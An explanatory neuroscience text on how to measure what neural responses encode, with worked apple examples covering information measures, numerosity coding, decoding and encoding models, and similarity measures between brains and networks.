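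The brain's own processing resembles such a reduction. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem, no stage of processing can carry more information about a feature than the stage that feeds it, so sensitivity to object category cannot rise between the eye and the higher visual areas. Specificity and invariance can still increase as processing discards variation in position, lighting and viewpoint.

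### What correlation leaves out

The most common measure of how two variables relate is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how well a straight line fits them. It has the same value whichever variable comes first. The noisy ripeness cell's spike count has a correlation of 0.89 with ripeness, but we can't tell from this value that the count reveals ripeness completely while ripeness explains only half of the count's variability.

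Correlation also misses relations that reverse direction. Suppose a quarter of the apples are unripe, half are ripe and a quarter are overripe, and a cell fires for unripe and overripe apples but not for ripe ones. The relation is U-shaped, and its correlation is exactly 0. But knowing whether the cell fires removes 1 of the 1.5 bits of uncertainty about ripeness, which gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 1.

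Correlation is also a poor guide to invariance. In the original hundred apples, a perfect ripeness cell would have a correlation of 0.8 with colour, only because ripe apples tend to be red. The XOR cell has a correlation of 0 with colour, but its invariance is also 0.

A low correlation indicates that a response depends only weakly on a feature when the relation is a straight line with normally distributed noise. If the feature is also normally distributed, the mutual information between the two is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 then corresponds to only 0.07 bits.

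### Where the measures break down

All these quantities depend on which features the researcher includes. In the apple experiment, including colour reveals that the supposed ripeness neuron responds to colour, but it doesn't expose cells that respond to other features correlated with ripeness. For example, a cell might respond only to softness, which matches ripeness in 95% of apples of each colour. Its sensitivity to ripeness would be 0.71, its conditional sensitivity given colour 0.64, and its invariance to colour 1. The cell would pass every test in the table even though it doesn't respond to ripeness.

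These measures also depend on the choice of stimuli. The colour cell's sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53 when colour matches ripeness in 90% of apples, 0.19 when it matches in 75%, and 0 when it matches in half, although the cell behaves the same way in each case. Pohl and colleagues note that spike trains responding to sound appear more specific when the sounds have a natural distribution. However, they do not recommend natural stimuli in general, because separating features that usually occur together requires an unnatural set of stimuli.

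When ripeness and colour match in 100% of the stimuli, the measures become misleading. Conditional sensitivity is 0/0, which at least shows that the stimuli cannot separate ripeness from colour. But if the colour cell also misfires at random now and then, it gets an invariance to colour of 1, even though it responds to colour. This is because ripeness fixes colour, so colour cannot explain any of the variability that remains once ripeness is known. A high invariance is meaningful only if the other feature varied while *s* stayed the same.

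With real data, researchers must estimate probabilities from a limited number of trials. They often sort responses into bins, which biases the result. Coarse bins can merge responses that differ in what they reveal, as the three-spike cut-off did. Very fine bins make responses seem more informative than they are. If every trial lands in its own bin, each bin contains one apple, and the response appears to reveal ripeness perfectly even when the firing is unrelated to ripeness.

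For a continuous response, specificity has no obvious value because it depends on how wide the bins are. Suppose a cell's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 spikes per second for unripe apples and anything from 8 to 16 for ripe ones. With bins 8 spikes per second wide, H(r) is 1 bit and specificity is 1. With bins of 4, H(r) is 2 bits and specificity is 0.5, and with bins of 1, H(r) is 4 bits and specificity is 0.25. Halving the bin width adds a bit to H(r) but leaves the information about ripeness at 1 bit, so specificity shrinks towards 0 as the bins get narrower.

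Researchers have set the scale in different ways. Rieke, Warland and Bialek chose bins small enough that finer ones would add little information about the stimulus. For the cell just described, that rule allows bins of 8, which give a specificity of 1 even though the cell's rate varies a lot at random. Tafazoli and colleagues instead divided by I(s,n;r), the total information the response carries about the stimulus. This leaves noise out of the denominator, so the noisy ripeness cell would score 1 rather than 0.5. Pohl and colleagues think the ideal limit is the rate at which later processes receive information from the response, but researchers can rarely measure that rate.

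Invariance is undefined when *s* completely determines *r*, because H(r|s) is then 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. This happens in Pohl and colleagues' XOR example. They give the cell an invariance of 1 to each of the two features when XOR is the feature of interest, but XOR already accounts for all of the cell's variability.

One could set the value to 1 by convention, since the other feature explains nothing, but cells that are almost perfect can still have very different invariance. Suppose two ripeness cells each fail to fire for one ripe apple in a thousand, so that both have a sensitivity of 0.99. If one fails at random, its invariance to colour is 1, whereas if the other fails only for yellow apples, its invariance is 0 because colour explains all its failures. Reporting I(n;r|s) in bits next to the ratio would help, because it is only about 0.006 bits for the cell that fails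 on yellow apples.

### The dispute over number in parietal cortex

Some neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, change their response with *numerosity*, the number of items in a set. Researchers dispute whether these neurons respond to number or to something that varies with it. More dots usually cover a larger area, sit closer together or have more total surface area, and no set of displays can vary number while holding all of these constant. Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019) point out in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities* that number equals density times the area the dots occupy, and also equals total surface area divided by average dot size. Doubling the number of dots in the same space therefore doubles their density.

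Recordings from single neurons in monkeys suggest that some neurons respond to number itself. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons whose activity changed steadily as the number of items increased from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within 100 milliseconds and did not depend on the items' size, density or colour. Other neurons are *tuned* to a particular number. For example, a neuron tuned to four responds most to four items and less to three or five. Correlation can miss this relation because the response rises and then falls as the number increases.

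Harvey, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Topographic Representation of Numerosity in the Human Parietal Cortex*, described a map of such preferences in people. In a talk on the work, *Topographic processing of numerosity in the human brain*, Harvey (2013) reported that the preferred number increases from the middle of the brain outwards, and that larger numbers take up less of the cortical surface. *Topographic representation of high-level cognition* (2014), a reply, objected that visual features which vary with number could also produce the map. Harvey and Dumoulin (2017), in *Can responses to basic non-numerical visual features explain neural numerosity responses?*, then compared the two explanations using displays with the same sequence of numbers but very different visual features. Number predicted the fMRI responses more accurately than the simple visual features did.

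Even if number explains a response better than each other feature does alone, several of those features together might explain it just as well. To test this, Castaldi and colleagues showed 20 adults arrays of 6, 10 or 17 dots, in three average dot sizes and two overall areas. They measured how much the patterns of brain activity differed between each pair of arrays. They then estimated, in a single analysis, how much of this came from differences in number, dot size, overall area, total surface area and density. Number contributed independently of the other four features in every region they examined, from the primary visual cortex to the parietal cortex. This is similar to showing conditional sensitivity.

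The result is more convincing for the parietal cortex than for early vision. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* reports that early visual responses rise with number, but are better predicted by the total contrast in the image across fine and coarse detail (aggregate Fourier power). Castaldi and colleagues did not include that feature among their five, so early visual cortex may be a real case like the colour cell, where the feature driving the response was left out of the analysis. The tuned responses in higher areas, however, followed number more closely than contrast.

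Evidence from perception also favours number. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* cites experiments in which people perceived number more quickly and accurately than density or contrast, which would be surprising if they had to work out number from those features. Burr (2026) argues in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* that people perceive number directly. That argument rests mainly on adaptation, in which looking at one number changes how later numbers appear. Neither argument establishes which neurons are responsible.

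### Dot size and the task

A response can be conditionally sensitive to number without being invariant, and the evidence on invariance conflicts. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which a patch of parietal cortex preferred different numbers depending on the size of the items. Harvey's summary of the 2013 map likewise reports that the tuning varies with simple visual features, though it describes the map as robust to them. Pohl and colleagues also cite a study in which overlapping parietal areas responded to both number and the printed size of Arabic numerals. They take such results to suggest that the cortex may represent a mixture of numerical and spatial size.

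Castaldi and colleagues, however, detected no effect of dot size in any region. Leaving density and total surface area out of the analysis made little difference, so those features were probably not masking an effect. The study could still have missed a weak effect with a sample of 20. The Harvey map also covers small numbers, while Castaldi and colleagues used at least six dots.

An effect of size in fMRI could come from cells that respond to both number and size, or from separate cells for each that share a voxel. Tsouli, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *The role of neural tuning in quantity perception*, propose that the brain has separate maps for number, size and duration, which overlap on the cortex. A voxel in the overlap would pool number neurons with size neurons, so it would lack invariance to size even if every number neuron in it had an invariance of 1. Deciding between the two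 accounts would require recordings from single neurons in the overlapping regions.

Pohl and colleagues reconcile the findings differently, suggesting that parietal neurons may represent a mixed quantity most of the time and become tuned to number only when the task requires it. Castaldi and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea, because participants judged number in some blocks and average dot size in others. In the parietal regions, a classifier identified the number of dots from brain activity with 67% accuracy when people attended to number, but with only 58% to 59% when they attended to size. In early visual areas, the task made almost no difference.

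Attention clearly strengthens the number signal. The proposal also predicts that a mixture should replace that signal when people attend to something else, but number still made its own contribution during the size task. Dot size had no detectable effect even when people attended to it. Density did contribute to parietal patterns during the size task, which is the best sign of a mixture in the data, but the change between tasks was not statistically significant. In monkeys, Roitman and colleagues found that the response to number did not depend on attention.

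The number a patch of cortex prefers can also depend on the range of numbers people expect to see. In *How neurocomputational mechanisms of number perception adapt to prior expectations*, de Hollander, Prat-Carrabin and colleagues (2025) scanned 39 people who estimated between 10 and 25 dots in one condition and between 10 and 40 in the other. Preferred numbers in the parietal cortex were higher in the wider condition. In the best-fitting model, their distance above 10 grew in proportion to the range, so a patch that preferred 15 dots in the narrow condition would prefer 20 in the wide one.

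This is a failure of invariance if *s* is the number of dots and *n* is the range. If *s* is instead the position within the range, the response is behaving as an invariant one would, since 15 and 20 are each a third of the way up their ranges. Kido, Yotsumoto and Hayashi (2024), in *Hierarchical representations of relative numerical magnitudes in the human frontoparietal cortex*, found that activity in early sensory areas mostly follows the absolute number, and that relative coding emerges gradually through the frontal and parietal regions. An experiment that used only one range could not have distinguished absolute number from relative position.

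## Decoding and encoding models

Sensitivity and specificity depend on whole probability distributions, which nobody can estimate by counting once there are many neurons. Twenty neurons that can each fire or stay silent have 1,048,576 possible response patterns, far more than an experiment has trials. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for direct counting at around ten neurons. Researchers usually fit a model instead. A *decoding model* infers the feature from the response, and an *encoding model* predicts the response from features.

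### Fitting and testing the models

Suppose a researcher records 50 neurons while a participant looks at 200 apples. For each apple, the data consist of 50 spike counts and a label, ripe or unripe. The researcher sets some of the apples aside and fits a decoder to the rest. The decoder is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each neuron's count by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "ripe" if the total is above a threshold. Fitting means finding the weights and threshold that best separate the ripe apples from the unripe ones. The researcher then runs the decoder on the apples set aside and scores its outputs. Often the researcher repeats the fitting and testing, using a different part of the data as the test set each time, and averages the scores.

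The decoder's score would mean little without a separate test set. With 50 neurons and only 40 apples, some set of weights would almost certainly separate the ripe apples from the unripe ones perfectly, even if the neurons fired at random. That decoder would be right about half the time on new apples.

The meaning of a good score also depends on how new the test data are. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) discusses a decoder that distinguishes a picture of a cat from one of a dog. If the test uses new responses to the same two pictures, success shows only that the pictures evoke different responses, which they must do even in the retina. Adding more pictures doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and testing. If the decoder works on cats and dogs it was not trained on, the response must separate the two categories to some extent, though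 the separation could depend on the ears, the eyes or something else.

An encoding model works in the opposite direction. The researcher describes each apple by features such as ripeness, colour and size, and fits weights that predict one neuron's spike count from those features. The researcher repeats this for every neuron, then tests how well the model predicts counts for new apples. Since no model can predict random noise, researchers often compare the model's score with a *noise ceiling*, the best score that any model could achieve on data that noisy.

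A decoder's fitted weights can be a very misleading guide to which voxels or features matter. Suppose one voxel's signal is ripeness plus noise, and its neighbour's signal is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers ripeness exactly, so the best decoder gives a large negative weight to a voxel that carries no information about ripeness.

Encoding models have a similar problem. A model with the features "ripe" and "red" can make the same predictions as one whose features are the sum and difference of those two. Good predictions therefore don't show that the neurons encode the particular features the researcher chose. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this mistaken inference the "feature fallacy". In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* likewise decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, although binary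 and decimal are different schemes.

### Why the scores are lower bounds

Accuracy records only whether a decoder's answer was right. A decoder that outputs probabilities can instead receive a *log loss*. If it gave the correct answer a probability of q, it loses −log₂ q bits, which is 0 if q was 1, 1 bit if q was ½, and more if q was lower. Over many trials, the average comes to:

average log loss = H(s|r) + D

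Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The average loss therefore cannot be lower than H(s|r), and it follows that:

(H(s) − average log loss) / H(s) ≤ I(s;r) / H(s)

The right-hand side is sensitivity, so a decoder's log loss gives a lower bound on it. The bound applies to the expected loss on new data. On a small test set, the estimate can exceed the sensitivity by chance.

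Three decoders can read the neuron that fires for three out of four ripe apples and one out of four unripe ones, and all give the right answer for 75% of the apples, yet have different losses. A decoder that assigns its preferred answer a probability of 75% has a loss of 0.81 bits, which yields the true sensitivity of 0.19. An overconfident decoder that assigns 90% has a loss of 0.94 bits, which yields only 0.06. One that assigns 99% has a loss of 1.67 bits and does worse than a decoder that ignores the neuron.

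The derivation for an encoding model is the same with *r* and *s* exchanged. The model's loss cannot be lower than H(r|s), so it gives a lower bound on specificity. A loss below H(r) indicates that specificity is above zero (Pohl and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round). The researcher chose the apples and so knows H(s), but has to estimate H(r) from the recordings. If that estimate is too high, the apparent specificity can be higher than the true specificity.

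A lower bound is enough to show that a response carries some information about a feature, but Pohl and colleagues point out that lower bounds alone are not enough to compare features. If decoders give a sensitivity of 0.3 for ripeness and 0.1 for colour, the true sensitivity to colour could still be 0.1 or 0.9. Concluding that the response carries more information about ripeness also requires assuming that the colour decoder did not miss much more information than the ripeness decoder did.

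### Variance explained and Fisher information

Encoding studies usually report the proportion of variance explained instead of log loss:

variance explained = 1 − var(r − prediction) / var(r)

This resembles specificity, with variance in place of entropy, but the two can differ a lot. The spike count of the noisy ripeness cell, whose specificity is 0.5, has a variance of 1.25. Only 0.25 remains once ripeness is known, so ripeness explains 80% of the variance. Another cell might always fire two spikes for an unripe apple, and either one or three for a ripe one. If its average is two in both cases, ripeness explains none of the variance, but its specificity is 0.67. Researchers can estimate variance reliably from much less data than they need for entropy.

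For a continuous feature, such as the tilt of a line, an encoding model can also show how precisely any decoder could recover the feature. *Fisher information* measures how much a small change in the feature alters the probabilities of different responses:

J(s) = E[(d/ds log p(r|s))²]

If a neuron's average rate in response to a stimulus s is f(s), and its noise is normally distributed with a constant standard deviation σ, its Fisher information J is (f′(s)/σ)², where f′(s) is the slope of the rate. For example, if the rate rises by 2 spikes per second for each degree of tilt and σ is 4 spikes per second, J is 0.25. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased decoder's estimates is at least 1/J, so their standard deviation is at least 2 degrees. With a hundred such neurons and independent noise, J is 25 and the limit falls to 0.2 degrees. A neuron like this fires most at the peak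 of its response, but the slope there is zero, so it contributes nothing to telling nearby tilts apart.

Fisher information thus sets an upper bound on decoding performance, while the performance of a fitted decoder is a lower bound on what is achievable. But the upper bound depends on the accuracy of the encoding model, and it can be too high if the model treats noise that neurons share as independent.

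### What a linear decoder can miss

Pohl and colleagues distinguish two ways of interpreting a decoder. It can be a tool for estimating how much information a response carries, in which case it should be as flexible as the data allow. If it is instead a model of what downstream neurons could read, it should be restricted to what those neurons can compute, which researchers usually assume is a weighted sum.

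Decoding and encoding models can give very different results, even for a population of two neurons. Let *s* and *n* be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The first neuron's response is *s* XOR *n*, and the second's is *n*.

| s | n | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 0 | 1 | fires | fires |
| 1 | 0 | fires | silent |
| 1 | 1 | silent | fires |

*s* is 1 when exactly one neuron fires and 0 otherwise, so the pair carries the full bit about *s*. But each neuron fires half the time whether *s* is 0 or 1, so the best linear regression gives both a weight of zero. It predicts ½ every time and explains none of the variance in *s*. A linear classifier with a threshold does better, because it can output 1 whenever at least one neuron fires. This is right 75% of the time, the most any linear threshold can achieve, and its answers carry 0.31 bits about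 *s*.

Both linear results greatly underestimate the information in the two neurons. A researcher who concluded from the regression's failure that the population has no information about *s* would be wrong. However, the 75% correctly describes what one simple downstream neuron could read.

Suppose we add a third neuron that fires only when the first two both fire. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, then *s* equals the first neuron plus the second minus twice the third, so linear regression recovers it perfectly. The third neuron adds no information about *s*, because the first two completely determine its activity, but it allows a linear decoder to use the information they already carried.

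### From the retina to object recognition

The third neuron could not have added information about *s* because of the data processing inequality, which holds whenever a later response r₂ depends on the stimulus only through an earlier response r₁:

I(s;r₂) ≤ I(s;r₁)

The two responses together carry exactly as much information about *s* as r₁ alone, because r₂ is only a processed version of r₁. They carry at least as much as r₂ alone, because ignoring r₁ cannot add information. So r₂ cannot carry more information about *s* than r₁ does.

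The retina's response therefore holds at least as much information about an object's identity as any later visual area gets from it. The inequality is less useful for comparing two areas inside the brain, because they seldom form a simple chain, and an area with a second source of input can carry more information than the one before it.

The amount of information in an easily read format increases from the retina onwards. Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated models can decode object category from early visual areas, whereas a linear decoder is often enough in the inferotemporal cortex, much later in the pathway. DiCarlo and Cox wrote in 2007 that when a feature is hard to read, the information is usually "badly formatted" rather than missing or noisy.

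### The case for linear decoding and the case against

The argument for using linear decoders is that a single neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear decoder can recover a feature, a neuron that received the same responses could recover it in one step. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) defines an *explicit* representation as one that biological neurons can decode in a single step, and linear decodability is the usual test for this. Some limit on the decoder is needed to distinguish visual areas from the retina, since a powerful enough decoder could find object identity in both.

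Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen also describe the test's limits. No single neuron is likely to receive input from the whole of the primary visual cortex (V1), so a decoder that uses all of it may find information that no real neuron could read in one step. They suggest limiting the decoder to a few neurons, or to neurons close together. The test can also be too strict. A neuron might respond according to how closely its input matches a preferred pattern, which is a plausible operation but not a weighted sum. Baker and colleagues make the same two criticisms. Counting everything that many linear decoders could extract together doesn't help either, because they could copy the responses and so preserve all the information.

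Pohl and colleagues object to fixing the format in advance. They accept that the brain may use linear codes for some features, especially those that matter most for survival. But even single neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, and a network with many layers can compute far more complicated ones. They think researchers should find out by experiment how complex neural codes are.

Some evidence suggests that linear decoding often loses little information. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear decoders of trial identity in several brain regions and found that they performed almost equally well. However, the decoders first reduced the activity to a few dimensions by partial least squares, which looks for weighted sums that vary with the feature. In the two-neuron example, no weighted sum varies with *s*, so this step would remove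 the information that a nonlinear decoder needs. The comparison supports linear decoding for the information that survives the reduction, but it cannot show how much nonlinear information the regions contain.

Linear decodability is a reasonable first guess about what the next neuron can read, and Pohl and colleagues allow for such guesses, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The problem comes when researchers treat linear decodability as part of what "represents" means, because a feature that the brain reads in two steps would then not count as represented, however much behaviour depended on it.

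### Measuring usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that states the assumed reader openly. It starts with a set V of permitted decoders. H_V(s|r) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the set can approach using the response, and H_V(s) is the lowest it can approach without the response. *V-information* is the difference:

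I_V(r → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

If V includes every possible decoder, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V includes only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, V-information is proportional to the variance that the best linear regression explains. For the two neurons above, V-information is 0 bits if V includes only decoders that turn a weighted sum of the neurons' activity into a probability. Adding the third neuron raises it to 1 bit, while mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

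Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decryption therefore increases usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as violating the data processing inequality, but the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more clearly that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

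V-information also differs from mutual information in having a direction, because predicting *s* from *r* can be much easier than predicting *r* from *s*.

A linear decoder's log loss gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, but given enough data, it measures linearly usable information directly. Without knowing the total information about ripeness or colour, a researcher can therefore support the claim that a linear decoder can read ripeness more easily. But the measure doesn't determine which set of decoders matches the brain, and changing the set can reverse the comparison.

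### Orientation in the primary visual cortex

The *tuning curve* of a V1 neuron gives its average response to each tilt of a line, which makes it a simple encoding model. Raising an image's contrast makes the curve taller but generally leaves the preferred tilt and the width of the curve unchanged. This makes a single neuron's rate ambiguous. Suppose neuron A prefers lines that lean left and neuron B prefers lines that lean right:

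| Line | Contrast | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left | Low | 8 | 4 |
| Leans left | High | 16 | 8 |
| Leans right | Low | 4 | 8 |
| Leans right | High | 8 | 16 |

If neuron A fires 8 spikes per second, the line could be leaning left at low contrast or right at high contrast. But A fires more than B whenever the line leans left, whatever the contrast, so a linear decoder that subtracts B's rate from A's and checks the sign is always right. According to Pohl and colleagues, Berens and colleagues showed in 2012 that orientation could be decoded from real V1 populations regardless of contrast, although individual neurons' responses varied with contrast.

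Identifying a stimulus may take only a few neurons. Li and colleagues used recordings from 8,991 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that saw 32 gratings at different orientations. Identifying one of the 32 gratings takes 5 bits of information. They estimated that 63 randomly chosen neurons halve the uncertainty about the grating, and that 613 bring the information to within 1% of the maximum. To get these figures, they measured how often each neuron was active for each grating, then simulated a population whose neurons varied independently once the grating was fixed. The simulation left out noise shared between neurons, which could make the true information higher or lower than estimated. The independent model predicted the correlations between neurons well for gratings but less well for natural images.

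Pohl and colleagues report that in 1988 the psychologist and neuroscientist Michael Paradiso used an encoding model of V1 to calculate the smallest difference in tilt that V1's responses could distinguish, and that this matched the smallest difference people could reliably detect. They count this as evidence that the brain uses V1's response. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the calculated limit depends on how many neurons the model includes. If noise is independent between neurons, including four times as many halves the smallest detectable difference. A later area that kept most of the same information would also produce a match.

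### Whether successful decoding shows representation

Someone can decode ripeness from the colour cell with 90% accuracy, even though the cell doesn't respond to ripeness. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that there is a general risk of mistaking what can be decoded for what is represented. They reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the idea that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. A classifier uses any difference that helps it tell conditions apart, and researchers usually don't know which differences it used. Restricting the classifier to weighted sums doesn't solve the problem, because even a linear classifier can use differences that the brain ignores.

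The main example is orientation in V1, where scientists already know a good deal about the code. Neurons that respond most to similar orientations sit together in columns, which are too fine for an ordinary fMRI voxel to resolve. Classifiers can still decode orientation from fMRI. They may be using slight differences in how voxels sample the columns, a larger-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even when a decoder recovers a feature that V1 represents, it may not be using V1's code for that feature.

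Decoding accuracy can also rank brain areas in a misleading order. Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most MT+ neurons encode direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Failed decoding can be misleading too. In monkeys, fMRI decoding did not recover the identity of faces from the anterior face patches, although single-neuron recordings show that identity is strongly represented there.

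One possible reply is that decoding is better evidence when it also predicts behaviour. In an experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged shapes, and researchers could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. Decoding depended on performance only in the lateral occipital cortex, where it succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they made mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues accept that this supports a role in behaviour, but do not think it is enough, because an area can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use.

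Ritchie and colleagues recommend adding a psychological model of how people use the information. For example, signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions, can be extended to predict faster answers for cases far from the boundary between two categories. In two studies, people did categorise objects faster when the brain's response lay further from a classifier's boundary. This test is more demanding than accuracy alone, but it doesn't fully answer Ritchie and colleagues' own objection, because an unused area whose activity closely followed that of a used one would show the same relation to reaction times. Ruling that out requires intervening on the brain's response.

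The objection is also stronger for fMRI than for recordings of spikes. No neuron receives voxel values as input, so a classifier trained on them may depend on something that exists only in the measurement. A decoder trained on spikes at least uses the kind of signal that other neurons receive. It still doesn't show which neurons matter, since *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) found that a well-chosen 5% of neurons could nearly reproduce a whole population's scores. Kriegeskorte and Douglas's claim for decoding is more modest than the dictum. They argue that decoding shows that information is present and gives clues about its format, but reveals little about the computation.

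### Reverse inference

The dictum is related to *reverse inference*, in which a researcher sees activity in a brain area and concludes that a person is in a particular mental state. The psychologist Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that such conclusions are weak if many other states activate the same area. Suppose an area is active in 80% of scans in which people feel fear and 40% of scans in which they don't. If half of all scans involve fear, activity raises the probability of fear from 50% to 67%. If only one in ten does, activity raises the probability from 10% to 18%, so fear is still unlikely.

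Pohl and colleagues write that a valid reverse inference depends on the specificity of the response. That isn't quite right under their own definition of specificity. The noisy ripeness cell has a specificity of only 0.5, yet an observer can tell without error from its spike count whether an apple is ripe. Random variation doesn't weaken the inference as long as the responses to ripe and unripe apples never overlap. The inference in the fear example is weaker because the area is also active in 40% of scans without fear, which is a failure of specificity in the medical sense.

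A decoder's held-out test measures how often its reverse inferences are correct, but only for the conditions in the experiment. A classifier trained on faces and houses has to label every response as one or the other, even when the person is looking at a dog.

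## Comparing representations between brains and models

Decoding and encoding models relate a response to a feature that the researcher has chosen in advance. Researchers can also compare two systems' responses with each other, for example to find out whether an artificial network trained to recognise objects responds to photographs much as the visual cortex does. They show both systems the same stimuli and compute a *similarity measure*, a score for how alike the responses are. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, cites a review that found well over 30 such measures in use.

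### Why neurons cannot be paired up

Nobody knows which neurons in one system correspond to which in the other, so researchers can't make the simplest comparison, which would match them one by one. A network layer might have 768 units, while a brain scan of someone looking at the same pictures gives a different number of voxels. Even two networks with the same design end up with different units in the same position when they are trained from different random starting points. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a single unit usually has no known interpretation, so a researcher can't specify what the two systems ought to agree about.

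Researchers can present the same stimuli to a brain and a model. For each system, they can work out how differently it responds to every pair of stimuli and put the results in a *dissimilarity matrix*. If the cortex responds almost identically to two apples and very differently to a third, they can check whether the network does the same. They don't need to pair neurons across the two systems, because each row and column of the matrix stands for a stimulus.

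### Four measures

Let X be a table of one system's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other system. Both tables list the same stimuli in the same order, but their neurons need not correspond. None of the measures below depends on a neuron's baseline, so we can first subtract each neuron's average response from its column. The size of a table, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

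*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares the two dissimilarity matrices. The researcher calculates the distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli *i* and *j*, here the squared Euclidean distance:

D(i,j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The researcher does the same for the other system and correlates the two lists of distances, counting each pair of stimuli once. Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Many studies use a different distance, such as one minus the correlation between two response patterns.

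*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the table XᵀY, which has one entry for every pairing of a neuron in X with a neuron in Y. The entry is large if the two neurons rise and fall together across the stimuli. CKA compares the size of this table with the sizes of the tables that each system gives when paired with itself:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

*Procrustes distance* treats each system's responses as a cloud of points, with one point per stimulus and one axis per neuron. After scaling both clouds to size 1, the researcher rotates or reflects one of them until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what separates them:

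d = min ‖X − YQ‖

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. If one system has fewer neurons, the researcher adds silent ones until the counts match. A convenient similarity score is 1 − d²/2, which is 1 when the clouds have the same shape.

*Linear regression* predicts each neuron in Y from a weighted sum of the neurons in X:

min ‖Y − XL‖²

The weights L can take any values. The score is usually the variance explained on held-out stimuli, or the correlation between predicted and actual responses to them. Regression used this way is an encoding model whose features are the units of another system.

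The measures differ mainly in which differences between systems they ignore:

| Measure | Differences that leave the score unchanged |
|---|---|
| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | Rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| RSA (squared distances, Spearman) | The same, plus anything that keeps the distances in order |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| Procrustes, after scaling | Rotation, reflection and overall scale |
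| Regression from X to Y | Any invertible recombination of the neurons in X |

Renumbering the neurons counts as a rotation or reflection, so none of these measures depends on the order in which a researcher lists them.

### Four apples

Suppose two areas respond to four apples, one for each combination of ripe or unripe and red or green. Area 1 has one neuron for ripeness and one for colour. Area 2 also has one of each, but its ripeness neuron responds three times as strongly.

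| Apple | Area 1 (s, n) | Area 2 (3s, n) |
|---|---|---|
| Unripe, green | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unripe, red | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ripe, green | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Ripe, red | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

Regression gives a perfect score in both directions, because multiplying or dividing by three is a weighted sum.

The Procrustes similarity between the two areas is 0.89. It is below 1 because area 1's responses form the corners of a square, area 2's form the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide, and no rotation turns one into the other. After centring, the entry of XᵀY is 3 for the two ripeness neurons, 1 for the two colour neurons and 0 elsewhere. The sizes of the response tables are √2 and √10, so the similarity is (3 + 1)/(√2 × √10).

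CKA is (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78. It squares the numbers that Procrustes uses, which gives the stretched ripeness direction more influence.

For RSA there are six pairs of apples, which fall into three kinds:

| The two apples differ in | Pairs | Squared distance, area 1 | Squared distance, area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ripeness only | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 10 |

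The Pearson correlation between the two lists is 0.59, because area 1 treats a difference in ripeness like a difference in colour, while area 2 treats it like a difference in both. The Spearman correlation is 0.87, because the order is the same except that area 2 breaks area 1's tie between colour and ripeness. It would also be 0.87 if the ripeness neuron in area 2 were 1% stronger or a thousand times stronger, since either change breaks the tie in the same way. With the 1% change, the other scores would be almost exactly 1.

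The Transmitter's essay notes that RSA and CKA, which seem to disagree here, are equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. In the apple example, this step takes each area's full table of squared distances, subtracts the row and column averages from each entry, and adds back the overall average. The Pearson correlation between the two centred tables is 0.78, the same as the CKA value.

The same measure can give different numbers depending on the formula used to report it. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) reports Procrustes similarity as 1 − d, which would turn the 0.89 into 0.54. A score of 0.8 therefore means very little unless readers know the exact formula and roughly what unrelated systems would score.

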